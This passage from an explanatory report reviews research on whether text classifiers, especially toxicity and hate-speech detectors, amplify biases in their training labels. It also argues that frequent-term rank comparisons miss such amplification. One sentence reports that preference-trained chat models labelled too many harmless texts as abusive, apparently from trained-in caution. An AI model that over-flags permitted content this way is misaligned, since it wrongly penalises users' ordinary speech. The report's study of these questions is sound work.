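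The difference is that Nakkiran and Bansal kept training until the network reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which is much simpler, illustrates why this might preserve the proportions. It gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture, so about 30% of new cats will match a mislabelled cat. Nakkiran and Bansal prove a version of this result for nearest-neighbour classifiers and conjecture that it holds for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

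If the network trained on random labels had memorised them in this way, it would presumably have labelled about 53% of the arrays "more sad". It labelled all of them "more sad", so it probably had not memorised the training labels. Whether a model copies a bias or amplifies it may therefore depend on how closely the model fits its training labels.

### Many weak clues

The decision rule cannot explain every case. When two classes are the same size, the most accurate classifier in the bell-curve example has no excess bias, but Leino and colleagues found that trained models could still heavily favour one class.

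One proposed cause is features that each carry only a little information. In a text classifier, these might be hundreds of ordinary words, each slightly more common in toxic comments. With too few training examples, the usual training method, gradient descent, gives such features too much weight. This does little harm if the errors favour both classes about equally, but if most of the weak features favour the same class, the errors add up and can outweigh strong evidence for the other class.

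One set of artificial data had two equally common classes, one strong feature for each class, and 1,000 weak features that all pointed towards the same class. The trained model put 74% of cases in that class instead of 50%. In similar simulations, the excess shrank as the training data grew. Some training methods other than gradient descent produced a much smaller excess, so gradient descent seems to be part of the cause.

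This kind of excess can be removed without losing accuracy. The better of the two remedies in the study keeps only the features with the strongest influence in each direction and drops the rest. It chooses how many to keep by looking for the smallest excess that does not reduce accuracy on the training data. Results on test data varied:

| Task | Excess before | Excess after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
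|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating faces as attractive | 7.7 points | 0.2 | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Prostate data | 47.3 points | 10.0 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Colon data | 23.1 points | 22.6 | 58.5% | 58.7% |
| Newsgroup posts about PCs or Macs | 1.6 points | 1.4 | 89.0% | 88.0% |

Only the last row involves text. Its excess was small to begin with, and removing features barely changed it. Text has the many weak features that the explanation requires, but one easy topic-sorting task is too little evidence to judge how much they matter for toxicity classification.

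### Rare groups

A model may also amplify bias because its training data contains too few examples of some group. Training minimises the average error over all examples, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has about 1% of the weight in that average.

Wang and colleagues studied the scoring of school science tests. They attribute the widened gap between English learners and other pupils to a shortage of high-scoring answers by English learners, which made up less than 1% of all the answers. The classifier therefore learned what a good answer looks like almost entirely from other pupils, and could score their way of writing as if it were knowledge of science. The two groups' writing differs enough that, given one answer from each group with the same score, a simple classifier could identify the English learner's about 80% of the time.

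Dixon and colleagues suspected a similar shortage of harmless comments containing "gay" in their Wikipedia data.

More training can help with rare groups, but it may take a long time. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split a model's total error into a part from the majority and a much smaller part from the minority. They prove that, under certain conditions, each solution that fits the whole dataset is close to one that fits only the majority. Training can arrive near the majority's solution first and then slow down, because the remaining error from the minority is too small to change the model quickly.

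In one image experiment where the minority was 3% of the data, the two solutions differed by only 0.6% of the overall size of the network's weights, but getting from one to the other took 469 passes through the training data.

They also measured how much more training a model needs to reach 90% accuracy on the minority than on the training data as a whole. In census records, where women with high incomes were 3% of the training set, it needed about five times as much. If training stopped early, the model would miss many of these women and exaggerate the link between men and high incomes. In a set of images where one class had 1% of its usual examples, the smallest network needed 450% more training to reach 90% accuracy on that class, and the largest needed 145% more. The delay disappeared when the class kept 80% of its examples.

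Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training. None of their experiments used text, and they mostly measured accuracy on the training data. Long training could also make a text classifier memorise its training comments, which might make it worse on new ones.

### Model size, training time and data

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* has the most careful experiments on how these factors interact. The researchers sorted pictures into two arbitrary classes and created two groups by inverting some of the pictures. Inversion is easy for a network to recognise and has no real connection with what a picture shows. The researchers could set the strength of the bias exactly by inverting, say, 20% of one class and 80% of the other. They then trained networks many times and used the directional measure to compare the labels with the predictions on held-out pictures.

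| Factor | Effect on amplification |
|---|---|
| Bias in the data | None when the data were unbiased; it then generally rose with the bias, but disappeared or became negative when group and class matched completely |
| Size of the network | High for small networks, lowest at a medium size, higher again for large ones |
| Amount of training data | Low for very small sets, higher for medium ones, falling again as the set grew |
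| Overconfidence | Fell as overconfidence rose among small networks; rose with it among large ones |
| Training time | Highest early on, then a gradual decline and a slight rise near the end |
| Ease of recognising the group | Negative when the group was hard to recognise, positive when it was clearly easier to recognise than the class |

A network is overconfident if, for example, it is right less than 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Overconfidence was only weakly related to amplification.

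The last factor seems to explain several of the others. Early in training, the network used the quickest available clue, whether a picture was inverted, and soon did well on pictures that fitted the pattern and badly on the rest. As it learned to recognise the objects, it relied less on inversion. When the researchers swapped the roles, making inversion the class and the kind of object the group, the network weakened the bias early in training.

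Small networks may amplify bias because they can learn only the easy clue. Large networks can learn both clues and may use the group to become more confident. A very small training set may reduce amplification, but only because the model never learns the general pattern.

Accuracy is not a reliable guide to amplification. As networks got deeper and wider, their accuracy kept improving even after amplification began to rise again. The researchers also varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Amplification was lowest when weight decay was nearly three times as strong as the setting that gave the best accuracy, so developers may have to give up some accuracy to reduce amplification.

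All these experiments used images with two classes and two groups. If the results carry over to text, they are worrying for toxicity classifiers, because an identity term is a single word and easy to recognise, while deciding whether a comment is toxic may require understanding the whole sentence. Small models and models stopped early would then probably amplify bias the most.

Theory complicates the advice about training time. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) analyse ridge regression, a simple statistical method that they also use to approximate basic neural networks. They find that longer training tends to increase amplification in models with more adjustable numbers than training examples, and to reduce it in smaller ones. However, they measure amplification as the difference in error between two groups under one shared model, divided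 by the difference when each group has its own model. A model could do well on this measure and still flag too many comments about one group, so their result does not directly contradict the image experiments.

### Training on a model's own output

Even a small excess can grow if developers use a model's predictions to train its successor. For example, a website might label the comments its classifier removed last year as toxic and train the next classifier on them. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied when this process makes bias keep growing.

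One example uses pictures of female health workers who could be either nurses or doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. If two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse", the most accurate classifier labels every new picture "nurse". Adding these predictions to the training data raises the share of "nurse" labels. A model that sampled its labels in the same proportions as the training data would label two-thirds of the new pictures "nurse" and keep the share the same.

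Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on the total drift. Suppose that a newly trained model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, and that this error does not grow as the data grow. If people label m new examples in each round and the model labels k, the bias never moves further from the original than

δ × (m + k) ÷ m

If a model is off by at most 2 points and labels 80% of the new examples, the limit is 10 points, no matter how many rounds follow. If it labels half of them, the limit is 4 points.

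Two image experiments show how much the classifier's initial error matters. In a collection where half the pictures were of dogs, the classifier matched that share closely. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the predicted share of dogs rose by 0.8 points. In the second experiment, which used activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model predicted women 90% of the time, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. With an initial error of 20 points, the limit is 100 points, so it gives no protection. Activities that leaned towards men became more male over the same period.

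A third experiment used text, but the model wrote it instead of classifying it. GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences from a collection in which 23% of the original endings were toxic. At first, 14.5% of its own endings were toxic. After 13 rounds, that share was unchanged when the model sampled its words, but fell to 11.5% when it searched for the most probable ending. This fits the decision rule, which tends to remove whatever is in the minority. The search method also increased the number of quotation marks per passage from 2.5 to 5.7. Deliberately overtraining the model to fit its training text much more closely kept the final number to 0.8.

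That last result supports the idea that models that fit their data very closely behave like samplers. But Taori and Hashimoto point out that language models often do not fit their data that closely, so developers cannot count on this behavior to limit bias amplification.

The limit also assumes that people's labels stay the same from round to round. Glickman and Sharot also asked new participants to judge the faces and then showed them the biased model's answer. The share of participants' first answers that were "more sad" gradually rose from 49.9% before they saw the model's answers to 61% in the last block of trials. If content moderators see a classifier's verdict before or between their own decisions, their labels may drift too, and adding more human labels would then correct the bias less than the formula implies.

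### Does balanced data prevent bias?

Researchers disagree about whether a model can be biased if its training data are balanced, meaning each group is equally common in every class. In *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024) call it "unlikely" that predictions will be more biased than the training data. They argue that a model cannot become biased against a group if its training data were unbiased.

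One study assumed that a model cannot be more biased than its training data. The researchers used Spearman's coefficient to compare bias in five sets of personal records with bias in the predictions of four kinds of model. Some values were negative, meaning that bias in the data and bias in the model moved in opposite directions. Because of their assumption, the researchers concluded that the model must be less biased than the data in these cases. The coefficient cannot test that assumption because it ignores the size of the bias.

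The argument is also incomplete. Even if unbiased data always produced an unbiased model, slightly biased data could still produce a very biased one, as the 60% example shows.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* gives some support to the narrower claim about unbiased data. It found no amplification when inverted pictures were equally common in both classes. But the researchers randomly selected the pictures to invert, so there was no other systematic difference between inverted and normal pictures. Real groups also differ in many unlabelled ways.

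Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested this with photographs of men and women. They first added random errors to the photographs' correct labels, such as the activity or objects shown, until the labels were as inaccurate as an image classifier's output. This kept ordinary mistakes from counting as bias. They then trained one program to predict a person's gender from these labels and another to predict it from the classifier's output. If the second program is more accurate, the classifier has added information about gender.

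In the balanced set of activities, the correct labels were almost useless for guessing gender. Guesses based on them were right 54% of the time, compared with 75% for guesses based on the classifier's output. After the adjustment for errors, the gap was 21.6 percentage points, up from 20.5 before balancing. For objects, the gap was 10.4 points, up from 9.9.

Their explanation is that balancing covers only what people have labelled. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are cooking, but the cooking pictures often include unlabelled children. The model may learn to associate children with cooking. If women appear with children more often than men do in the collection as a whole, the model will then predict cooking too often for women. In support of this, removing clues to gender from inside the network cut amplification by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

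However, the comparison was not quite fair. The program that worked from the classifier's output received raw scores, while the other program received only yes-or-no labels. Scores contain more detail, some of which may reveal gender without ever changing a prediction, so the excess in the final predictions could be smaller than the one measured.

Some measures would miss bias that a model adds when the labels are balanced. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, give the example of a balanced set of cooking pictures in which mostly the women wear hairnets. A model might use the hairnets to predict that a cook is a woman, but the directional measure would report zero because the labels contain no association to amplify. The simple difference between two gaps avoids this weakness because it also counts a gap that was absent from the labels.

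Recent theory also allows for bias without biased labels. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers a model that scores applications, and defines its bias as the average change in score when the same application is altered to look as if it came from a man instead of a woman. For a model trained on biased labels, this equals

bias of a model trained on unbiased labels + (label bias in favour of men × change in how male the application looks)

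The first term may not be zero, because the alteration may change features that help to predict the correct label, and the score will change with them. If "how male the application looks" is a probability, it can change by at most 1, so the second term cannot exceed the bias in the labels, and any excess would have to come from the first term.

Subramonian and colleagues also show that the difference in error between groups can be larger with one shared model than with a separate model for each group, even when the groups are the same size and the data has no misleading correlations.

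The Wikipedia experiment by Dixon and colleagues offers some direct evidence for text. Balancing the worst-affected identity terms removed less than a third of the unevenness in false positive rates. Some of the rest may have come from terms they did not balance, or from the artificial test sentences. But even with the counts for particular words balanced, the model evidently still treated the test sentences differently depending on which group they named.

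## What experiments on text have found

Experiments on text leave little doubt that classifiers learn associations between words and labels and use them to make predictions. There is less evidence on whether classifiers amplify these associations, because few researchers measure an association in both the labels and the predictions for the same texts. Some published numbers still allow a rough estimate of amplification.

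### Occupations in online biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which names the person's occupation, and trained three kinds of classifier to predict the occupation from the rest. For each occupation, they then measured how often each classifier predicted correctly, separately for women and men.

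The more women an occupation had, the better the classifiers recognised its women compared with its men (correlations of 0.82 to 0.86). Deleting first names and words such as "she" and "Mr" narrowed these gaps, but the correlations were still 0.71 to 0.74, so other words in the biographies must reveal gender.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also showed how such gaps can make an imbalance worse. For any occupation,

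women's share of correct predictions = women's share of the occupation × (true positive rate for women ÷ true positive rate for everyone in the occupation)

If women are a minority of surgeons and the classifier recognises them less often than it recognises men, they will be an even smaller minority of the surgeons it finds.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, later trained a newer kind of classifier on the same biographies, with the pronouns removed. The classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the surgeon was a man. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) counts 1,972 women among the collection's 13,273 surgeons, or 15%. By the formula, women would make up about 12% of the surgeons the classifier recognised.

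This is amplification among the correct predictions. True positive rates alone cannot show whether it holds across all predictions, because the incorrect ones could cancel it. A classifier will also mistake some people for surgeons, and many of them are probably physicians, about half of whom are women in this collection. Suppose it recognised 70% of the male surgeons. If it also mistook just 2% of the physicians (about 770 people) for surgeons, and half of those were women, women's share of all predicted surgeons would return to 15%. If nearly all of those physicians were men, the amplification would remain.

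### Labelled data and pretraining

Most text classifiers now start as a language model pretrained on a huge amount of general text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on their labelled data. A biased prediction could therefore come from either stage.

Steed and colleagues tried to separate the bias that comes from pretraining from the bias that comes from the fine-tuning data, using the biographies and the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had studied. They fine-tuned several versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. For some versions, they first added random noise to the pretrained model or applied a method for removing its stereotypes. For others, they skipped pretraining. None of this made much difference to which occupations and identity terms fared worst. The correlation between the patterns of bias with and without pretraining was 0.93 for the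 biographies and 0.64 for the comments.

The labelled data explained more of the bias than the pretrained model did. A 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation went with a 6.5% increase in the true positive rate for women relative to men. A 10% increase in how often an identity term appeared in toxic comments went with a 6.3% increase in the term's false positive rate. A large increase of one standard deviation in the pretrained model's negative associations with a term went with an increase of only 3.7% in that rate.

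Rebalancing the labelled data did little to fix the bias. When Steed and colleagues evened out the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the pattern of bias stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.94). When they deleted every mention of the identity terms from the training comments, the pretrained model's new pattern still had a correlation of 0.93 with the old one, and the model classed the one-word text "gay" as toxic. They suspect that the model had learned from the web that people often use the word as an insult.

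Without pretraining, deleting the terms removed the old pattern (a correlation of 0.09). This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the model without pretraining classified comments poorly. Before any deletions, it was right only 67% of the time, whereas a model that never flagged anything would have been right about 90%.

These results show that disparities in the predictions follow associations in the labels, as expected if the classifier either reproduces or amplifies those associations. They also make the cause of any amplification harder to identify, because when an association is stronger in the predictions than in the labels, the excess may come from text that the classifier's developers never saw.

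More recent work gives pretraining a larger role. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of 19 Bengali datasets to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Of the 38 resulting classifiers, 61% gave significantly more positive scores to text about men and 24% to text about women. Classifiers based on the model pretrained for Bengali were generally less biased than those based on the multilingual model. No dataset produced classifiers that were unbiased for all three of gender, religion and nationality. Das and colleagues did not compare these scores with the associations in the labels, so the biases could be inherited, amplified or new.

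### Words that give away a label

Other experiments concern ordinary words that happen to predict a label. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A single word should not determine the label, but in SNLI, a widely used training set, people had labelled 2,368 of the 2,381 examples containing "nobody" as contradictions.

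*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* tested whether models pick up such associations. For each label, the researchers found the 50 words most strongly tied to it in the training data. They then compared a model's accuracy on test examples where one of these words appeared with its usual label to its accuracy where the word appeared with a different label. Versions of RoBERTa fine-tuned on SNLI, and on a collection of possibly duplicate questions from the website Quora, were more accurate when the word appeared with its usual label. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance was below 1 in 10 quadrillion. The evidence from a third collection, QNLI, was mixed.

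The researchers then gave more weight to training examples with unusual labels, balancing thousands of words at once. The imbalance for single words fell, but the imbalance for pairs of adjacent words rose:

| Collection | Training examples | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 549,367 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
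| QNLI | 104,743 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| Quora questions | 363,831 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

New models trained on the reweighted data still showed strong evidence of bias for SNLI and Quora. Pretraining cannot be the whole reason, because small networks trained from scratch on the same data were biased too. For Quora, the evidence of bias in these networks became stronger after reweighting. One likely explanation is that the models relearned the old associations through word pairs. Another is that giving a rare kind of example more weight does not add variety, so the data still contain fewer ways in which "nobody" can appear without a contradiction.

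The accuracy test shows that models use an association, but a model can fail it without amplifying that association. Suppose 100 texts contain a word, and people gave 80 of them the word's usual label. A model choosing between two labels gets 76 of the 80 right (95%) and 17 of the other 20 (85%). The test would count it as biased because it is clearly more accurate on the usual label, yet it assigns that label to 79 texts (76 + 3), one fewer than people did. If it got only 12 of the 20 right, it would also count as biased, but it would assign the usual label to 84 texts (76 + 8) and amplify the association.

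Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, came closer to measuring amplification. They trained three language models on 238,766 pairs of Chinese questions to decide whether the two questions meant the same thing. They called a word biased if it appeared at least three times and at least 80% of the pairs containing it had the same label. The word for "handy", for instance, appeared in 35 pairs, 33 of which people had labelled as matching. About 41% of the training pairs contained a biased word.

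For each label, the researchers counted the test pairs that a model gave that label and divided by the number that people gave it. A ratio above 1 means that the model assigned the label more often than people did. They then checked whether the ratio was higher when a biased word was the main reason for the prediction. They identified those cases with LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction by making small changes to the text.

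The ratio for words tied to "matching" was 26% higher in such cases on questions from a voice assistant, 6% higher on deliberately difficult questions, and almost unchanged on held-out questions from the same source as the training data. The ratio for words tied to "not matching" was 7% higher on the difficult questions but slightly lower on the voice assistant questions.

Du and colleagues attribute the exception to another shortcut, the models' tendency to match questions that share many words. They therefore repeated the analysis on voice assistant questions with nearly identical wording. This time, the ratio for "not matching" rose when a biased word dominated, for example from 0.74 to 0.83 for one model. But almost all these ratios were below 1, so the models still gave the label less often than people did. In these cases, the biased word brought the number of predictions closer to the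 number of labels.

The selection of cases may also exaggerate the effect. A word that pushes a model towards "matching" is more likely to be the main reason for a prediction when the model predicts a match. A fairer comparison would include every test pair containing the word, regardless of LIME's results.

Researchers have since tried to automate the search for such shortcuts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a program that proposes patterns in the wording, checks on separate data that each one is associated with a label, and then alters texts to test whether the classifier's predictions change. The last step is necessary because a pattern can be strongly associated with a label in the data without affecting the model.

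### Identity terms in hate speech

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, studied hate speech data from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. For each site, they used pointwise mutual information to rank words and word fragments by how strongly each was associated with the hateful label. They then combined the four rankings and had two people sort the top 200 terms. Some terms, such as "stupid", were plausible signs of hate, while others, such as "women", "muslim" and "gay", only named a group.

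They fine-tuned BERT, another pretrained language model, on each site's posts and measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless posts that named a group. They also trained versions in which a placeholder replaced the group names in the training posts. F1 here is a measure of accuracy that gives the hateful and harmless classes equal weight:

| Site | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, with placeholder | F1, original | F1, with placeholder |
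|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 11.3% | 7.5% | 75.8 | 76.4 |
| Twitter | 11.0% | 5.4% | 68.8 | 66.7 |
| Gab | 31.4% | 13.6% | 71.3 | 69.7 |
| Stormfront | 15.7% | 9.9% | 78.3 | 76.4 |

The drop in false positives shows that the original classifiers relied heavily on the group names. Whether they amplified the association depends on how many hateful posts they missed. For Gab, the false positive rate was 0.314. If people labelled less than 24% of the posts naming a group as hateful (0.314 ÷ 1.314 = 0.24), the classifier must have flagged more of them than people did, even if it missed every hateful one. People labelled about 7% of all Gab posts in the data as hateful, although the share was presumably higher for posts naming a group.

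Some of the excess would be general over-flagging, because Ramponi and Tonelli gave hateful posts, which were rare, extra weight in training.

The error rates also depended on where the test posts came from. The classifier trained on Twitter posts wrongly flagged 11% of harmless Twitter posts that named a group, but 42% of such posts on Gab and 40% on Stormfront. A developer who tests a classifier only on posts like its training data could badly underestimate how often it wrongly flags harmless posts from other sites.

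In a study of toxic comments, *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury and Katsigiannis (2023) fine-tuned three language models on Civil Comments and compared their errors on comments about marginalised groups, such as Muslims and Jews, with those on comments about other groups, such as Christians. They define "overamplification bias" as the difference between the numbers of training comments about the two kinds of group. They took the term from Shah and colleagues, who use it for exaggeration by the model, but they wanted to measure the imbalance in the data before a model could exaggerate it. Their formula doesn't include the model's predictions, so it cannot detect amplification in the sense used in this report.

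For one of the models, this quantity had a correlation of 0.988 with the gap in false positive rates. That correlation is based on only three data points, one each for gender, race and religion. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in ten. The difference between the groups' toxic shares in the training labels had a correlation of 0.984 with the same gap. Both quantities are highest for religion and lowest for gender, so the correlations cannot show which of them matters.

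Elsafoury and Katsigiannis swapped the identity words in their training comments so that each group appeared in the same contexts, and found that this improved fairness more than their other changes to the data. Steed and colleagues had little success with rebalancing, but they had only changed how many texts mentioned each group, or deleted the mentions. They attributed this to the surrounding sentences staying the same. If they are right, the two results are compatible, and the contexts a word appears in matter more than how often it appears.

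### Inside a language model and in its output

An association can be stronger inside a model than in its output. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) examined the link between gender and eight professions in GPT-2. They compared the model's training text with 250,000 samples of its writing and with its internal representations, the lists of numbers that encode each word in its context.

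On average, the bias score was 0.047 higher in the representations than in the training text, and 0.010 lower in the generated text. For comparison, Wikipedia's text scored 0.10 for nurses and 0.27 for pilots on a similar measure. The differences varied a lot by profession. Of the eight professions, three had a lower score in the representations than in the training text, and five had a higher score in the generated text.

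The finding about the representations is the less certain of the two. The researchers measured the training text with a program that counted male and female words near each mention of a profession, but they measured the representations with a small classifier trained on people's judgments of which gender a passage associated with the profession. When they tried both counting and human judgment on Wikipedia, the human judgments were more extreme than the counts for seven of the eight professions. Some of the apparent amplification may therefore come from the difference in method.

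The generated text is easier to compare with the training text because the same program measured both. The comparison suggests that GPT-2 roughly reproduced the bias in its data. OLMo's output leaned further towards men than its training text did. But OLMo was completing prompts about particular occupations, while GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, so GPT-2's output was probably more similar in kind to its training text.

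Bommasani and Liang point out that an association that doesn't appear in a model's generated text could still affect its predictions after someone fine-tunes it as a classifier. The Wikipedia experiment with "gay" may be an example.

### Old labels and new kinds of classifier

Since 2025, researchers have paid more attention to models used on text unlike their training data. Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, examined a classifier that assigns topics to news stories and was trained on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. The newspaper's staff had given 22,332 articles the topic label "blacks". The correlation between this label and the word "blacks" was 0.82.

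The researchers used LIME to see which words made the classifier choose the topic "blacks". These words included "racial" and "racism", but also "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women". A Fox News story about hostility to Asian Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic scored 0.35 for this topic, above the threshold of 0.2, mainly because it contained the word "racism". A CNN story on the same subject scored 0.04.

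Three of four stories about the Black Lives Matter movement scored between 0.65 and 0.77. The fourth scored 0.02 because it mostly used the abbreviation "BLM". The classifier was also less confident about stories from news outlets serving Black readers than about those from other sources, even among stories it assigned to the topic.

These are only a few stories, chosen because the researchers expected problems. In them, the classifier applied an association from its training period to text in which writers used different words, so it missed relevant stories and included irrelevant ones. This failure differs from both simple reproduction and amplification. Bhargava and colleagues had no human topic labels for the new stories, so they could not tell whether the association had become stronger overall.

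An association learned from text on one subject can also spread to others. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned on financial advice from Reddit in which right-wing views were over-represented. The model's political leaning shifted on unrelated topics, and tests limited to financial questions would not reveal that shift.

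Many developers now skip fine-tuning and ask a language model to classify each text. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reviews research on this approach. Some models trained to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, labelled too few texts as abusive, perhaps because most of the examples in their training data were harmless. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat, also trained on human preferences, labelled too many, perhaps because that training made them cautious. These models are several generations old, so current ones may behave differently. A general tendency to flag more or fewer texts is not in itself amplification.

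Developers also use prompted models to label training data. The same review describes evidence that models differ in their political leanings when they label media bias. If a tester compares a classifier with the model-generated labels it learned from, a perfect match will only mean that the classifier has copied the labeling model's bias.

### What a frequent-term comparison would have caught

The clearest measurement of amplification in text is still the small effect found in school science tests. The results on biographies suggest a larger effect for some occupations, unless false positives cancel it. Most of the other experiments show only that models rely on an association, although many of the researchers had the labelled test texts needed to measure changes in class rates.

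Comparing frequent terms would have missed most of what these researchers found. Many of the words that predict a label are too rare to be included. "Handy" appeared in 35 of 238,766 question pairs, so it would not be among the top 50 terms, or even the top 1,000. "Nobody" is more common, but its association with contradictions can hardly get stronger. A model that predicted a contradiction whenever the word appeared would raise the word's class rate from 99.5% to 100% and leave its rank unchanged.

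In the biographies, a tester could compare the most frequent terms for people labelled as surgeons with those for people predicted to be surgeons, keeping pronouns in the lists. If women made up 15% of the labelled surgeons but 12% of the predicted ones, the count for "she" would be about a fifth lower in the predictions. Under Zipf's law, that would move a word from 30th place to about 38th. In a list of 50 terms whose order was otherwise the same, Spearman's rho would still be 0.997.

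The Gab classifier might have produced a visible change. Suppose people labelled 15% of the posts containing a group's name as hateful, and the classifier caught 70% of these. With a false positive rate of 31.4%, it would flag 37% of the posts containing the name, two and a half times as many as people did. If other terms kept their counts, the name could move from thirtieth place to twelfth, but rho would fall only to 0.98.

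The news classifier is the most likely to fail the comparison. "Blacks" would rank high among the terms in articles that *New York Times* staff had assigned to that topic, but much lower in recent stories that the classifier assigned to it, because journalists now rarely use the word as a noun. This change in usage alone would probably make the correlation low, which would be a useful sign that the training data was out of date but not evidence of amplification.

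## What the comparison says about fairness

People usually test for amplification because they want to know whether a classifier is fair. The argument for fairness is that the frequent terms come in the same order whether texts are grouped by label or by prediction, so the model has not strengthened any association in its labels and therefore treats each group as the labels do. On this argument, the labels are fair, so the model is also fair to the people who write the texts and to the people described in them.

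The argument's first step fails because a term's class rate can change a great deal without changing the term's rank. Even if a tester measured the class rates directly and found no amplification, the classifier could still be unfair.

### Unfair labels and samples

Matching the labels is fair only if the labels are fair and the texts are a fair sample. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five collections of tweets that people had labelled for abuse. They then ran the classifiers on two much larger sets of tweets. One came from users whose vocabulary resembled that of Black neighbourhoods in the United States, the other from users whose vocabulary resembled that of white ones. Most kinds of abuse showed the same pattern:

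| Tweets in training collection | Predicted class | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 24,783 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 91,951 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| 91,951 | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| 20,360 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 16,849 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 6,909 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Some of the difference could come from a few words. For example, a variant of the n-word that many African Americans use casually appeared in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore also compared only tweets containing the same word. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed, but some remained large. Among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the largest collection predicted hate speech in 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned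 ones. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the study cannot rule out real differences in how abusive they were. It also cannot show whether the classifiers amplified the bias in their training labels or only reproduced it.

Davidson and colleagues suspect that much of the bias arose before training. Several of the collections were built by searching for tweets that contained words from a list, and in at least one of them this brought in too many tweets in African American English. Annotators may also have misread the dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes an experiment in which annotators became less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably written in. Expert annotators may not be enough to prevent the problem. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the smallest collection, and its classifier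 still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often.

A frequent-term comparison would not detect any of this. The classifier trained on 24,783 tweets labeled about 99% of tweets containing "bitch" offensive, whichever group they came from. If the annotators had labeled such tweets in much the same way, the word would rank high in both lists and help raise the correlation.

Annotators' stereotypes can affect the labels too. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, asked 857 American adults to rate eight social groups for warmth and competence, and then to judge whether 56 posts about those groups were hate speech. Participants labelled more posts hateful when they thought the group was more competent, about 3% more for each point on an eight-point scale, perhaps because they were more willing to defend groups they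 respected. In a collection of 27,665 posts labelled by trained annotators, however, posts were less likely to be labelled hateful if they mentioned a group associated with competence in ordinary English text.

The two results are not directly comparable because both the posts and the annotators differed. The 857 adults saw seven disputed posts about each group, while the larger collection reflected what people wrote on Gab, where some groups attract far more hatred than others. Still, a model that copied either set of labels perfectly would score 1 on a frequent-term comparison.

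Davani and colleagues also trained three kinds of classifier on the larger collection, 100 times each. All three wrongly flagged more posts about groups associated with coldness or incompetence in English text. The trained annotators had disagreed most about posts mentioning these groups. The pattern for missed hate speech varied between the kinds of classifier.

Biased labels can also make a growing disparity look smaller, as *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows for models that outline objects in pictures. The researchers deliberately corrupted some of the labels and kept the correct ones for comparison. When they raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75% in one collection, the gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 measured against the correct ones. Adding data does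 not reliably fix the problem, because more training examples from a disadvantaged group can harm that group if the labels are biased, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025).

### Equal associations, unequal errors

A model's errors can fall more heavily on one group even if every label is correct and the model amplifies no bias. *Directional Bias Amplification* illustrates this with COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The researchers compared two racial groups while varying the threshold score at which a defendant counts as high risk. Amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold. But at every realistic threshold the false positive rates differed widely, so among defendants who did not reoffend, one group was much more likely to have been classed as high risk.

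Both results can hold because wrong flags and misses cancel in a group's class rate. A group with more toxic texts gives the model more to miss, so it also needs more wrong flags to restore the balance. Take the earlier example in which people labelled 28% of the comments containing "gay" as toxic, and 8% of the others, and suppose that the model misses a quarter of the toxic comments in each set of 100:

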